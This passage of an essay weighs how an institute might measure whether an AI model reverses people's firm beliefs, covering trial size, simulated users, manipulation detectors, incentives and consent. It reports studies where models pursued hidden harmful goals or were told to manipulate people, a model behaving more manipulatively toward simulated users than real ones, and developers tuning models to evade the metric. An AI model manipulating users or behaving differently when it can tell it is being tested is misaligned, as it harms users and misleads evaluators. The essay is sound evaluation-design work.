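The last row presents the biggest problem. An AI that reverses the positions of 4% of firm opponents is fairly easy to distinguish from a neutral chat that reverses 2%, but much harder to distinguish from human persuaders who reverse 3%. An institute with a limited budget might show that the model overturns firm positions without being able to tell whether it does so more often than people do.

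These numbers are large but feasible. The 2025 study of 19 language models by Hackenburg and colleagues had well over 28,500 participants. The assumed return rate of 60% is slightly cautious, since 69% of participants returned in the ten-month follow-up described earlier, and 81% of those in the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues completed its final survey.

The institute could save money by testing several questions at once, since someone with no firm view on assisted dying may have one on nuclear power. It could also use the same neutral group for several models. Testing in other countries would add to the cost, but a rate measured in Britain may not hold elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

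### Could simulated users replace people?

The institute could instead have one AI try to persuade another that plays the nurse. This would be far cheaper and put no volunteers at risk, and the institute could run a million conversations overnight. But simulated people seem least realistic in the respects that matter most for this evaluation.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared AI simulations with 391 real people in the UK. The participants gave their position on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading comments from Reddit. Six AI models then each played every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting position. Five of the six showed no consistent bias toward one side. But the simulated people changed their positions more often than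 the real ones, though by smaller amounts, and generally took extreme positions less often.

A reversal of a firm commitment is a rare, large move from an extreme position. A simulation with too few extreme positions and too many small changes could match the average shift and still get the reversal rate badly wrong. When the models had to guess the starting positions as well, all six failed to reproduce people's final answers. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference, so the institute could not simulate a nurse realistically from her age, job and temperament. It would have to ask real people for their positions first.

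Simulated people can also be persuaded by mere repetition. Moore and colleagues programmed a persuader that only repeated that the statement under discussion was true, or that it was false. In one conversation, it shifted a simulated person's position by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments shifted the same simulated person's position by less than 0.01. The team ranked this persuader alongside five leading AI models. It came first or second with ordinary simulated people, but last with a more structured simulation that tracked a network of related beliefs. A developer could therefore make its model look more or less persuasive by choosing a different simulation.

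An AI judge scored the structured version's behaviour 81 out of 100 for how human it seemed, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for the ordinary versions. But the structured version was only slightly better than the ordinary ones at reproducing particular people's final beliefs, and the team calls that result a pilot.

The AI under test may also behave differently with simulated users than with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues told their model to manipulate people, 30.3% of its responses to real participants contained a manipulative cue, compared with 64.5% of its responses to simulated ones. Simulations could still help the institute rehearse the trial and find conversations worth studying, but it would need real participants to measure the reversal rate.

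### Could software detect the influence instead?

Another shortcut is to scan transcripts for manipulation without asking anyone what they believe. The best test of this idea comes from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), which presents PUPPET, a dataset of 1,035 conversations. People in the US and UK chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal that could harm the user, such as encouraging needless spending. In others it had a benign hidden goal or none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

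The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from four existing systems for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores were not significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, was weakly related (a correlation of 0.14, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The detectors may still have been good at finding manipulative language, which they were designed to do. But manipulative language often fails to persuade, and a polite, factual answer can change someone's views a lot. Detectors and reversal rates therefore measure different things, so one can't replace the other.

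Asking AI models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each conversation and the person's first rating, then predicted the second rating. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, which is moderately good, but even the most accurate model, GPT-4o, had a typical error of 20 points. Predicting the average change for everybody would have given a typical error of about 22.

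Some of the models' success may also have come from the first rating rather than the conversation, since people who start with extreme scores tend to move toward the middle anyway. According to the paper's summary, the models underestimated how much people change, but the detailed results are mixed. The average change was 3.3 points, while without personal details about the participants, GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek's model 3.2, Google's 5.5 and Meta's 6.1. Newer models may do better. For now, a company could use such predictions to choose which transcripts people should read first, but not to count reversals.

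Detectors may be more useful for protecting users than for measuring influence. In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, some participants saw a notice during the conversation whenever the AI used a manipulative tactic. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the AI's hidden goal, compared with 15.3 points among people who saw no notices. Before using such notices widely, a company would want to check that they don't also make people dismiss honest arguments.

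### A model that never corrects anyone

If a low reversal rate earned a developer a better safety rating, the easiest way to improve its rating would be to build a model that never challenges its users, even when their beliefs are false. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events more than a fact sheet or an unrelated chat did. A developer trying to minimise reversals would have a reason to remove this ability. The incentive would be worse if large changes counted for more, because very large changes in the experiments by Costello and colleagues were mostly corrections.

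The institute could partly solve this by scoring factual questions separately. On those, it would credit the model for reversals toward the well-supported answer and penalise it for reversals away from that answer. It could also measure whether the model hardens people's existing views, which would expose a model that agrees with everyone.

Neither remedy works well for moral questions, where a developer could train its model to avoid the subject. A chatbot that declined to discuss assisted dying would cause no reversals, but the nurse might have wanted to hear the other side. The institute should therefore publish how often the model argued its assigned side. Costello and colleagues checked this automatically, and their results for GPT-5.2 would have been hard to understand without that check, because the model usually argued against the conspiracy theories it was told to promote.

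A better remedy is to treat a high reversal rate only as a reason for experts to read the transcripts, not as a score. A developer whose model persuaded people fairly would then have little to fear from a high rate. The institute should also keep its questions secret and change them regularly, so that developers cannot train a model to be cautious only on those subjects.

### Is it right to overturn volunteers' convictions?

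If the AI raises the reversal rate from 2% to 4% in a group of 1,900, about 38 people will give up a firm position because of the study. Existing experiments mostly avoid this problem by choosing people or topics with less at stake. Costello and colleagues accepted only people who were unsure about their conspiracy theory. Shen and colleagues left out extreme and illegal harms, and Akbulut and colleagues invented the supplements their participants chose between. These precautions are sensible, but they are also why the experiments show so little about firm commitments.

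One defence of the trial is that people hear arguments against their political opinions all the time, and many would willingly take part in a study that offered more. Millions may also be talking to the same model already, with no consent form and no correction afterwards. I find this defence persuasive for policy questions, but much weaker for religious faith or a decision about surgery, where a reversal could make someone lose their community or harm their health. The institute should leave those subjects out, along with people who are recently bereaved or in crisis, even though it would then learn least about the users most at risk.

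The evaluation should also test the model without telling it to deceive anyone. Volunteers would then encounter roughly what ordinary users do, although the model might still say false things.

Fully informed consent could distort the results. Costello and colleagues warned participants beforehand that some information might not be accurate. It would be more honest to warn them also that the AI may try to change a view they care about. But this might drive away people with the firmest views or put them on their guard, which would make the measured reversal rates too low. The institute should accept that risk, because volunteers who did not know what the study might do to them have not really agreed to it. After the conversation, it could follow Akbulut and colleagues, whose participants watched a video about the study's true purpose, read an explanation and had to complete a quiz on it.

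### A record of what people believe

The evaluation needs a record of people's political or moral positions, how firmly they hold them and which arguments persuaded them. This information is sensitive, and European data protection law gives political opinions and religious beliefs special protection. The record is also what someone planning to manipulate these people would want.

More realistic studies collect more data about their participants. In the field experiment, the people assigned to hidden persuasion had 92,308 chat sessions on the researchers' platform. Participants who already used AI could also bring a document from their usual chatbot describing their preferences, so that the study's chatbot would suit them.

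A trial with volunteers can limit the danger. The institute can ask only about the questions it is testing, store names separately from answers, and destroy the link between them after the last follow-up. It needs to publish only the rates for each group.

A company that monitored its users for reversals would have fewer safeguards than a trial. It would have to infer positions on subjects such as religion from the chats of people who never volunteered, and keep those inferences for months to see whether they changed. In the invented example, it would wrongly flag about 12 people for each one it flagged correctly, which makes it hard to justify keeping records of what every user believes. A trial can get a more useful answer from a few thousand people who agreed to take part.
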